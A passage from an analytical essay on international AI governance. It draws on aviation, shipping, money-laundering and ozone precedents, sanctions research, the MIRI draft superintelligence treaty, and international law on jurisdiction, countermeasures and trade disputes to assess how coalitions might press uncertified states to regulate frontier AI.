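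Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of each member's own certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because they lose trade by doing so and each hopes the others will do it instead. Under this rule, the restrictions would already be in every member's law. A government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified state would have to persuade the other members to change the rule or risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

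Small states could ask the organization to examine their firms, while still imposing penalties themselves. States with frontier laboratories would presumably inspect their own, to keep trade secrets from international staff. The organization would then certify the American or Chinese regulator without seeing much of what that regulator supervises.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter version of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting the scheme with a few major countries, whose trade rules would then give others a reason to join.

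### Tracing AI in goods

A ban on chatbots from an uncertified state would be fairly simple to apply, because customers know whose service they are using, but a ban on goods that embody AI would be much harder. Suppose a carmaker buys braking software from a supplier, and one of the supplier's programmers wrote part of it with a model trained in state B. This can't be seen in the finished car, and the carmaker does not know about it. The supplier may not know either.

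Timber has a similar problem, since certified and uncertified planks look the same. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, deals with it through "chain of custody" audits, in which every firm that handles the wood keeps records for an auditor. Trager and colleagues think AI products might need something similar and point to techniques for marking digital files, though they accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A mark on a file helps only while someone preserves it, and a programmer who copies a model's suggestion into a larger program leaves no mark.

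The governments behind the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, faced almost the same question. The treaty required them to consider banning imports, from countries outside the treaty, of goods that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer contained them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, but they kept the bans on the chemicals themselves and on products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

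An AI coalition could make the same distinction by banning models, AI services and products that contain a model, such as robots, while allowing goods merely designed with AI. Customs officers could enforce that rule, but it would block much less of state B's trade than a wider ban and so put less pressure on its government.

### Rating foreign aviation regulators

The closest working model is how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign aviation regulators. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. According to the FAA's internal order *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), the agency then began to examine whether foreign regulators, rather than their airlines, followed the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. It visited 12 countries and made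 the programme permanent in 1992.

FAA inspectors look at eight elements, including the country's aviation law, the training of its inspectors and its ability to resolve safety problems. They then put the country in Category 1 if it meets the standards or Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The EU instead lists unsafe carriers, whether or not they fly to Europe, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

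An FAA policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) cites two figures as evidence that the programme works. The first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators, and by 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. The comparison probably overstates the programme's effect. Since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from the list if they have no flights to the United States, no shared flight numbers and little contact with the agency, and it now does this after two years of inactivity instead of four. A country with a weak regulator can therefore leave the list without improving, which raises the percentage.

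Individual cases show more about how the pressure works:

| Country | Downgraded | Restored | Interest in the US market |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | 2015 | Airlines already flying there |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | One of its main international markets |
| Thailand | 2015 | April 2025 | No flights at the time |

Thailand took almost ten years to regain its US safety rating. Thai Airways had ended its loss-making American flights shortly before the downgrade, ch-aviation reports, so the lower rating did the country little harm. Thailand moved faster when its main markets were at stake. ICAO published a serious warning about its regulator in 2015, and Japan and South Korea stopped accepting new Thai flights. Thailand resolved that warning by October 2017. The US regulator and ICAO did not raise identical problems, and three countries make a small sample, but the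 pattern suggests that governments reform sooner when their airlines stand to lose business.

A government may also reform because it hopes to gain access to a foreign market. Trend's *FAA completes review of Kazakhstan aviation safety oversight* (2026) reports that FAA inspectors assessed Kazakhstan in September 2026, after its airline Air Astana applied to fly to the United States.

Help mattered as well as pressure. Airways' *FAA Returns Mexico to Highest Safety Category* describes how the FAA repeatedly sent safety experts to Mexico during the two years of restrictions. A restored rating is not permanent. The FAA reassessed Mexico in August 2026 and made observations on 21 of the 339 points it checked, according to La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026). It planned a follow-up visit for December and a final result in February 2027.

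An AI version would start at a disadvantage, because the FAA could measure countries against standards that governments had been developing since the 1940s, and nothing comparable exists for testing frontier models. The effect on safety is also uncertain. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried far more passengers. But better aircraft, navigation and training would have reduced accidents under almost any system of oversight.

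### Inspecting ships under lax flags

A merchant ship is subject mainly to the law of the state whose flag it flies. Some states sell registration to foreign owners and have done little to check the ships. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships calling at their ports.

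An inspector who finds a serious defect can detain the ship until the owner repairs it. The Memorandum's members pool their records and sort flags into white, grey and black lists by how often their ships were detained over three years. Ships under a blacklisted flag face more inspections, and a ship that inspectors keep detaining can lose access to every port in the group. Staying out of the safety treaties does not help a flag state, because the main treaties require port states to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than those of members.

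Inspectors detained ships in about 9.5 per cent of inspections in 2000 and about 3 per cent in 2019, though the rate has since risen to around 4 per cent. Malta and Cyprus, both large registries, were on the black list around 2000 and reached the white list within the decade. The lists were not the only cause, because both countries also had to tighten their oversight to join the EU in 2004. The system does not reach ships that never visit these ports, including many old tankers that carry Russian oil under false or obscure flags.

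Unlike the FAA ratings, the shipping lists let a well-kept ship from a poorly rated flag state unload if it passes a closer inspection. An AI coalition could likewise require extra tests of every model from a poorly rated state and admit those that pass. Careful laboratories would then suffer less for their government's failings, but they would also put less pressure on the government.

### The grey list for money laundering

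The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, issues 40 recommendations for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check a country's laws and 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors bring cases. A country with serious gaps goes on the "grey list" and agrees to a plan for fixing them. The countries with the worst gaps, currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, go on the "black list".

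Banks and investors respond to a country's grey-listing with more checks, higher charges or withdrawal, although the FATF does not ask anyone to penalise listed countries. In a 2021 working paper, IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Part of this very large effect may have other causes, because listed countries often have political or economic troubles that also deter investors. A 2016 study of bank payment messages by Matthew Collin and colleagues found a smaller effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10 per cent fewer payments.

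The list has led governments to pass laws. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that compliance with the recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But these figures mostly measure which laws countries have passed. The FATF report they come from found that about half of the countries had the necessary laws on identifying the true owners of companies, but only 9 per cent were effective in practice.

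Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested such laws directly for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries, and asked for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. International pressure may have changed how firms in the havens actually behave, while the states that apply most of that pressure had less reason to fear it.

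An AI certifier could run the same kind of test. Its staff could pose as customers, ask data centres in each state for a large block of chips without showing a licence, and count how many agree.

South Africa's experience suggests that a determined government can do more than change the law on paper. The FATF grey-listed the country in February 2023, and the agreed plan required more investigations and prosecutions as well as new laws. South Africa left the list in October 2025. It has no rules for general-purpose AI, but its government strengthened a different set of regulators within three years when its banks and borrowers had money at stake.

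### The ozone treaty's ban and fund

The Montreal Protocol combined a threat with an offer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Bans on many products containing CFCs were to follow. Non-members that could show they already obeyed the protocol's limits were exempt. Developing countries also had ten extra years to phase out the chemicals.

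China and India still stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and should help pay for the alternatives. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. It began with $160 million for three years and a promise of up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty.

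Nobody can separate the effect of the ban from that of the fund, because they applied at the same time. The ban plausibly led South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, to join in 1992. It was seldom used, since almost every country with much to lose joined.

Ozone was also an easier problem than AI safety. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, so a country that gave them up could still make refrigerators. A state that halts a frontier project because its models are dangerous has no substitute to switch to, and its government may think it is giving up a military advantage.

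### How often economic sanctions work

Economic sanctions provide a much larger set of cases, though most concern wars, weapons or attempts to remove a foreign government. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 cases since 1914 and judged 34 per cent at least partly successful. They scored both how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, each from 1 to 4, and counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

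Robert Pape, a political scientist, had already disputed an earlier edition of the book. It covered 115 cases, of which it counted 40 as successes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five of them, which is a success rate of about 4 per cent. He sorted the 40 as follows:

- In 18, he thought the use of force had settled the dispute.
- In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession.
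- Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as economic sanctions.
- Three were impossible to judge.
- Five were genuine successes.

The gap comes mainly from what each side counted as a success. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped produce the result, even alongside other pressure, while Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve it without force. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that few foreign policy tools would pass such a test if governments had to use them alone.

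Both counts may also understate how effective the threat of sanctions is. If a government gives in to a threat, nobody imposes sanctions and the case may never enter the data. The remaining cases disproportionately involve targets that had already decided to resist.

Asking a state to create an AI regulator looks more like the modest demands for which sanctions work best. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, compared with roughly a third or less when the aim was to change a regime, stop a military campaign or weaken an army. Asking a state to regulate a frontier project that it backs probably belongs with the harder cases. The trade disputes that Pape excluded are also relevant, because a government that makes access to its market depend on safety rules is asking for a concession much closer to those sought in trade disputes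 than to a surrender.

### When a state gains by joining

A simple calculation shows how large a coalition has to be. Suppose state B gains 8 a year from having lax AI rules, for example because laboratories move there. If every other country refused to buy its AI products, it would lose 20. The coalition buys a share *s* of those exports, so its ban costs B 20*s*. On these figures B should join when:

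20*s* > 8, or *s* > 0.4

The coalition therefore needs to control more than 40 per cent of B's market. But B may find other buyers. If they replace half of the lost trade, the ban costs B only 10*s*, and B joins when *s* is above 0.8. If they replace more than 60 per cent, B does better outside even when *s* is 1, though in practice a coalition that large would leave few other buyers.

The coalition can make joining easier by offering benefits to members. Suppose it gives them technical help and computing power worth 3 a year to B. B then gives up a net 5 by joining, so a weaker ban could be enough to persuade it to join.

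| Share of lost trade that other buyers replace | Share of B's market the coalition needs, ban only | Ban plus an offer worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% |
| A quarter | 53% | 33% |
| Half | 80% | 50% |
| 70 per cent | B never joins | 83% |

Each new member can also make the next one more likely to join. Suppose the coalition buys 35 per cent of the AI exports of both B and a neighbour, C, and neither can find other buyers. C gains only 6 from lax rules, so its threshold is 30 per cent and it joins. If C buys 10 per cent of B's exports, the coalition now buys 45 per cent of them, and B joins as well.

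The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties in the 1990s. In his models, agreements without penalties tend to attract few members or require little of them, because each country can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. In a 1997 paper he showed that a ban on trade with outsiders can bring in every country, as long as members apply it only once enough of them have joined. A ban by three small countries would mostly hurt those three. Members must also have an interest in carrying out the threat. The ozone ban met this condition fairly well, because it stopped CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and selling back to members.

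William Nordhaus applied similar reasoning to climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model of 15 regions, club members adopted a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Without the tariff, no club formed that cut emissions much. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent attracted most regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in, because the cost of joining had risen more than the penalty for staying out.

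Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods partly because customs officers cannot easily measure the carbon that went into each one. A coalition could similarly avoid having to trace who used which AI model by putting a flat tariff on everything from an uncertified state. But this would hurt farmers and clothing workers who have nothing to do with AI, and it would be harder to defend under trade law.

These models treat the gain from lax rules as an ordinary economic benefit. If B's government thinks a frontier model could decide a war, it may value its project at far more than 20, and then no trade ban in the example is large enough.

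### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, has proposed a treaty for that situation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out rules to stop anyone from building an AI that is better than humans at every mental task. They believe such a system, built with current methods, could well cause human extinction.

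The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

Scher and colleagues want to cover non-parties because they think one such system anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. In a blog post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that non-parties would undercut law-abiding companies, give members a place to hide projects, and attract researchers who wanted to escape the rules.

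The draft treaty first offers non-parties incentives to join. States that join could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost of monitoring. States that stay out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would even limit ownership of potentially dangerous chips to members.

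Members would also have to stop their own citizens and companies from helping banned research anywhere, whether by funding it, teaching it or supplying equipment. A researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue that work could face arrest.

If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate. The blog post lists economic sanctions, then cyberattacks on the project, then seizing or disabling its hardware, and in extreme cases destroying it. Members would be subject to the same measures, and a state that left would have a year to help dismantle its large clusters. Whether international law would allow the use of force here is a separate question.

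Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the largest obstacle is that governments do not yet want such an agreement. They wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They hope leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. If the two countries did agree, they would have great leverage over others, because they dominate AI development and almost every country trades with them. If either stayed out, the coalition could not realistically coerce it.

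Technical progress is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴·² is about 100), so a developer could train it without reporting it. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research to slow this progress. But a small research group is much easier to hide than a data centre, and non-parties could continue the research with whatever chips they had.

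The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than the MIRI team suggests. They aim for at least the level of adherence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has achieved, and give North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to states that pursue dangerous technology. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, despite severe sanctions. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a good record for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be a failure if a single superintelligence could kill everyone. That helps to explain why the draft's final measure is force. Even the threat of force might not be enough, because a government that expects an attack has a reason to hide its project or finish it quickly.

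### Threats compared with offers

A threatened trade ban costs the coalition nothing if the host state gives in before the ban starts, but coalition members lose trade every year if the state refuses. An offer is expensive only if the state accepts it. A coalition that expects most states to join quickly may therefore prefer threats, especially if offers would mean paying states that were going to join anyway. Offers also give governments a reason to hold out for more, as China and India did before they joined the ozone treaty.

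Threats do little to help when a government wants a regulator but cannot find anyone able to test a model. ICAO has dealt with a similar problem in aviation. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan revealed a serious safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained the country's staff on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Trager and colleagues cite this as a model for AI. Their proposed organization would go further by doing much of the inspecting itself.

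Lending inspectors to small states would be cheaper than building a new agency in each one, and the inspectors would apply the same tests everywhere. But they can only report what they find. The host state still needs a law that lets them in and an official who can act on their reports. Trager and colleagues would withhold full certification until the state has both. South Africa or Kenya could probably meet these requirements with some help.

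A state that protects its laboratories has little reason to want inspectors, and an offer large enough to persuade it to regulate might reward it for having taken the risk. Access to computers in the coalition's data centres could work better than cash, because the coalition can end that access if the state breaks the agreement.

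## Testing whether a measure is legitimate

People in state B who are harmed by a trade ban had no vote on the coalition's rules and cannot remove the politicians who made them. People in the coalition's countries likewise had no vote on whether B's laboratories should train dangerous models, although they would share the consequences. A measure against B is legitimate if the people it harms have good reason to accept it, even though they did not choose it.

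Legality is only part of legitimacy. A government can lawfully cut off a foreign customer without giving warning or reasons and still treat that customer unfairly.

### Who may make rules for outsiders

On the traditional view, a state has only the duties it has accepted, by signing a treaty or by going along with practices that become customary law. The judges in the *Lotus* case wrote that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will. This protects small countries, because Kenya can refuse a treaty as freely as the United States can. *Sovereignty, self-determination, and the duty to cooperate* (Parrish, 2023) relies on similar principles to argue for limits on regulating foreigners abroad. But one government can also refuse a rule that almost everyone else wants, and leave the others with the risk.

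Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, argues that governments should act as trustees for humanity as well as for their own people. He gives three reasons. A people cannot control its own life if foreign governments' decisions shape it. Everyone has equal moral worth, so a government has to justify treating foreigners worse than its own citizens. Each state also keeps outsiders off part of an earth that belongs to everyone, so it owes them an explanation.

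The duties he derives from this are modest, and a government can still put its own citizens first. It must consider foreigners' interests, let affected people take part in its decisions, and accommodate them where it loses nothing by doing so. If a catastrophe is possible, it may have to accept some loss.

Both sides in an AI dispute would owe these duties. B would have to hear foreigners before allowing a laboratory to train a model that might cause a pandemic, and the coalition would have to hear people in B before banning their exports. But Benvenisti means trusteeship to limit governments, especially powerful ones, and does not want anyone to use it to justify intervention, so it gives the coalition no new power over B.

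In 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in an advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, reads the opinion as support for his theory. The support is limited because the Court used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations, and its advisory opinions are not binding.

Ryngaert (2021) is more permissive. In *Ryngaert's Selfless Intervention*, he thinks a state may regulate a global problem despite a weak territorial link if neither a treaty nor the host state deals with it. The rule must serve a widely recognised common interest, preferably one endorsed by an international agreement. His example is a trade restriction that supports the goals of the Paris Agreement on climate change. This would help a state that can point only to a small risk from a foreign laboratory. However, frontier AI has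 no equivalent of the Paris Agreement, so the enforcing state would find it harder to show that others share its aim.

Ryngaert also wants the enforcing state to restrain itself by giving affected foreigners a voice, accepting equivalent foreign rules and compensating people who lose out. He concedes that selfless intervention is "somewhat of a mirage", because states rarely act for the common good unless they also benefit. A government with strict rules at home, for example, wants its companies' foreign competitors to bear the same costs.

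In *Jurisdiction Unbound*, Krisch (2022) worries more about who can use these powers. He found that in several areas of business regulation, states now claim jurisdiction based on very thin links to their territory. Many states may therefore have a valid claim over the same company, but only a few have a large enough market to make foreigners obey. The United States and the EU do this most. Krisch calls the result oligarchical because a few governments in effect make rules for everyone.

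Krisch doubts that the usual remedies are enough. A judge who weighs another country's interests does so as an outsider. Letting the most closely connected state act first does not help if that state sees nothing wrong. Consultation gives foreigners a hearing but no say in the result. He would prefer joint institutions in which the affected populations help to set and apply the standards, though he thinks these are unlikely to succeed at present.

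In *Cooperative national regulation to secure transnational public goods* (2022), a reply to Krisch, Roger O'Keefe accepts that some economically powerful states exploit the law of jurisdiction. But he points out that many treaties already require their parties to use it cooperatively. An AI treaty could similarly require each party to prosecute developers on its territory who skip agreed tests. That would answer much of Krisch's objection for states that join the treaty, but not for those that don't.

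Past protests suggest which measures foreign governments will tolerate. Krisch finds that governments more readily accept measures that conform to international standards or come after consultation, and that they object less to reporting duties than to criminal penalties. When the EU included foreign airlines' flights in its emissions trading scheme, more than 20 states protested, and the EU eventually suspended the contested rules.

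### The charge of imperialism

European powers once used treaties to exempt their citizens in the Ottoman Empire, China and Japan from local courts and place them under consular courts instead. Some critics see a similar pattern in modern laws that reach abroad. Evan Criddle, an American law professor, argues that such laws often violate peoples' right to govern themselves. He accepts laws that apply to a state's own citizens abroad or that hold foreigners to rules their own state has accepted, but objects to most laws that rest on the effects principle.

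In *Extraterritoriality and Self-Determination*, William Dodge replies that Criddle considers only the people a law binds and overlooks the people it protects. Foreign hackers who interfere in an election also limit a people's ability to govern itself. Dodge adds that customary law comes largely from what states do, and that states have long regulated based on effects. Ireland-Piper (2026), in *Extraterritoriality, Climate Change, and National Security*, also defends extraterritorial laws and notes that Criddle's own theory permits them when they serve shared legal norms.

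Dodge has the stronger legal argument, because a general right can hardly cancel decades of contrary practice. Criddle's objection is still useful for comparing measures. He allows a state to set standards for what enters its market, though he worries that when a market is as large as the EU's, its standards bind everyone in practice. So he could accept an EU ban on selling an untested model, but he would object if the EU told a laboratory in B how to test a model that never left B.

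Weaker states sometimes want powerful ones to act beyond their own borders. UN negotiators discussed a draft treaty on business and human rights that would have let people sue a company in any country where it had substantial business. According to Krisch, almost all the governments from the global South that commented were fairly positive, while the strong objections came from business groups, which appealed to national sovereignty. Many poorer states cannot control a multinational company alone. A small country harmed by a foreign chatbot might likewise welcome EU action, but the EU would then decide what counts as harm.

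### What a non-party owes

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If the United States, China and 50 other countries agreed to license every large training run, a country outside the agreement would have no duty under it to do the same unless it accepted that duty in writing. The rule could also become customary law if enough states followed it and treated it as binding, but a state that objected persistently from the start would normally be exempt.

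Coalition members can still change how they deal with B. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but did break a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. A coalition that wants to stop selling chips to B should therefore check its members' trade agreements with B first.

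B also has duties that do not depend on an AI treaty. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a lead and zinc smelter in Canada damaged crops and trees in Washington State, and the two governments agreed to arbitrate. The tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also limited the smelter's future emissions.

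The ICJ developed this duty in *Pulp Mills* (2010), after Uruguay authorised two mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, and that customary law requires an environmental assessment if an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had broken a river treaty by failing to inform and consult Argentina properly, but that Argentina had not proved that the one operating mill caused unlawful pollution.

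By analogy, B may be in breach if it knows that a laboratory is training a dangerous model and makes no effort to supervise it. Lawyers usually expect less from a state with few resources, but they still expect it to try. The analogy is imperfect because the cases concern fumes and rivers, and governments disagree about how far the duty covers harm through computer networks. Litigation may also achieve little, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and in *Pulp Mills* it declared the breach but let the mill keep running.

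### Countermeasures and force

If state B breaks a duty to state A, A may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise violate A's own obligations to B. For example, A might suspend landing rights that an aviation treaty gives to B's airlines. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A must first call on B to comply, and must normally give notice and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and end when B complies. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

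A state's response to another state's breach may be unlawful if it is disproportionate. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a dam project it shared with Czechoslovakia on the Danube. Czechoslovakia later diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water along that stretch into a canal on its own territory. The ICJ held in 1997 that Hungary had broken their treaty, but that the diversion was unlawful because it was disproportionate.

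A coalition faces the further difficulty that the Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures to help an injured one. But A does not need a countermeasure if its act is already lawful. For example, if no treaty obliges A to sell chips to B, A can refuse without proving that B did anything wrong.

The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Training a dangerous model is not an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike first if an attack is imminent, but a laboratory that may one day build a superintelligence would rarely meet even that test. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it began operating, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. It did not condemn the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian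 nuclear sites in 2025, but that is poor evidence that the law has changed, because the United States could have vetoed any such resolution.

The final steps in the MIRI draft, which include destroying a non-party's hardware, would therefore need the Council's approval or a very broad reading of self-defence. Members would have agreed to such measures in advance, but lawyers dispute whether that agreement would justify attacking a member that had since withdrawn its consent.

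### Binding every state through the Security Council

The Security Council can require states to act even if they have not signed a particular treaty, because all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. It used this power in April 2004 to adopt Resolution 1540, a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted supplying nuclear technology to other countries. The resolution requires all states, including those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to outlaw attempts by private groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their export.

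A committee of the Council collects national reports and connects states that need help with states that offer it. More than 180 governments have reported, but the resolution sets no automatic penalty for failing to comply.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require every state to license large training runs by private laboratories and punish unlicensed ones. It would give unregulated jurisdictions a legal duty to act, and its committee could help them comply. If it followed the original closely, it would cover private actors but not state-backed projects.

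Several governments objected in 2004 that the UN Charter lets the Security Council respond to particular threats, but not write general laws. India argued that the Council should not impose duties that states had declined to accept by treaty. The objection would be especially serious for AI because the United States and China, as permanent members with vetoes, could help write the rules and then block any attempt to enforce them against themselves.

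Defenders of the Security Council reply that states accepted its powers when they joined the UN, and that a treaty can take many years to negotiate. They also point out that dozens of states spoke in an open debate before the unanimous vote on Resolution 1540. This defence would be more convincing for an AI resolution that expired once a treaty replaced it and applied the same limits to American and Chinese laboratories.

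### The shrimp dispute

Trade law gives a detailed example of how a state can fairly press others to meet its standards. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, generally forbids import bans. Article XX makes exceptions for certain aims, including the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. A state that relies on an exception may not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

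Shrimp nets can trap and drown sea turtles. The United States required its own shrimp boats to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape through a trap door. A 1989 law known as Section 609 also banned shrimp from countries without comparable protection. At first, the government applied the ban only around the Caribbean. Environmental groups sued, and an American court ordered it to apply the ban worldwide from May 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

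In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, accepted the aim of the ban. It held that turtles were an exhaustible resource and that their migration through American waters gave the United States a sufficient connection to them. But it found several faults in how the government had applied the law:

- The United States in effect required other countries to copy its own programme, whatever their conditions. It even rejected shrimp caught with approved devices if the country was uncertified.
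- It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four Asian countries.
- Caribbean countries had three years to adapt and received more technical help. The Asian countries had about four months.
- Officials could refuse certification without a hearing, written reasons or an appeal.

*Understanding the WTO*, the organisation's own guide, stresses that the United States lost the shrimp-turtle case because it discriminated, not because it wanted to protect the environment. Critics in developing countries were still unhappy with the ruling. Raghavan (1998), in *Shrimp-Turtle Ruling Against US of No Benefit to South*, emphasised that the tribunal had accepted the American law as a valid conservation measure. Raghavan (1998), in *Trade*, reported that several WTO members accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers when they met to adopt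 the ruling. A tribunal that judges whether governments have acted legitimately can therefore be accused of overreach itself.

The United States kept Section 609 but revised its guidelines in 1999. A foreign programme now had to be comparable in effectiveness to the US one, but could use different methods if local conditions justified them. Officials had to tell a country why they planned to refuse certification and let it respond. The United States also offered technical help more widely, allowed some shipments from boats that used the devices in uncertified countries, and joined talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

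Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before it could impose a ban. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in October 2001. It required the United States to make serious efforts to negotiate in good faith, but reasoned that requiring a finished agreement would give every negotiating partner a veto. IATP, an American agricultural policy group, quotes the US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, welcoming the ruling as confirmation that the turtle law was consistent with WTO rules.

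*The Law of Strangers* (Benvenisti and Shlomo Agon, 2017) finds that concern for outsiders has played a significant role in WTO rulings since 1995. That role is harder to maintain today because the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a lower panel can now stall the case by appealing.

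### A checklist for AI measures

The shrimp rulings, the law of jurisdiction and Ryngaert's restraints suggest seven questions:

- Does the enforcing state have a real connection to the conduct, such as a sale on its market?
- Has it published the criteria, so that a developer can tell in advance what it must do?
- Does the target get notice, reasons and a chance to answer? Software that selects suspects can make this harder, as Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, warn about AI tools against money laundering.
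- Does the enforcer hold its own laboratories and those of its allies to the same standard?
- Would a less burdensome measure work as well, including acceptance of an equivalent foreign test?
- Do poorer states get enough time and help to comply?
- Can an independent body review the decision, and will the measure end once the problem is fixed?

Even a measure that passes every test would not satisfy Krisch, because people in the host state would still have no share in the decision. The tests also need some flexibility. In an emergency, for example, a government may have to act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

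| Test | AI Act order restricting a model | June 2026 US directive | Coalition's refusal to sell chips to a non-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real connection | Strong if the developer sells in the EU | Strong, because Anthropic is American | Strong for members' exports, weaker for chips made elsewhere |
| Published criteria | Mostly | None for this case | Possible in the treaty |
| Notice and hearing | Yes, with an exception for urgency | No hearing beforehand | Easier for the state than for each laboratory |
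| Equal treatment | Yes on paper | No | Only if members obey the same limits |
| Least burden | Milder steps are available | Doubtful | Doubtful if the ban covers harmless uses |
| Help for poorer states | Little | None | Possible |
| Independent review | EU courts | Limited | Only if members create a tribunal |

An order under the AI Act does best on legitimacy. The Act borrows a rule from EU product safety law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, and the developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the order. The main weakness is that the Act has no general procedure for accepting a foreign regulator's approval of a model in place of the EU's own checks.

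Judges could still disagree about equal treatment. Most orders will probably affect American or Chinese companies. One judge might think this just reflects where the laboratories are. Another might ask for evidence that the Commission examines Mistral, a French developer, just as strictly. They could also disagree about a model that a company uses only internally, because its connection to the EU is weaker.

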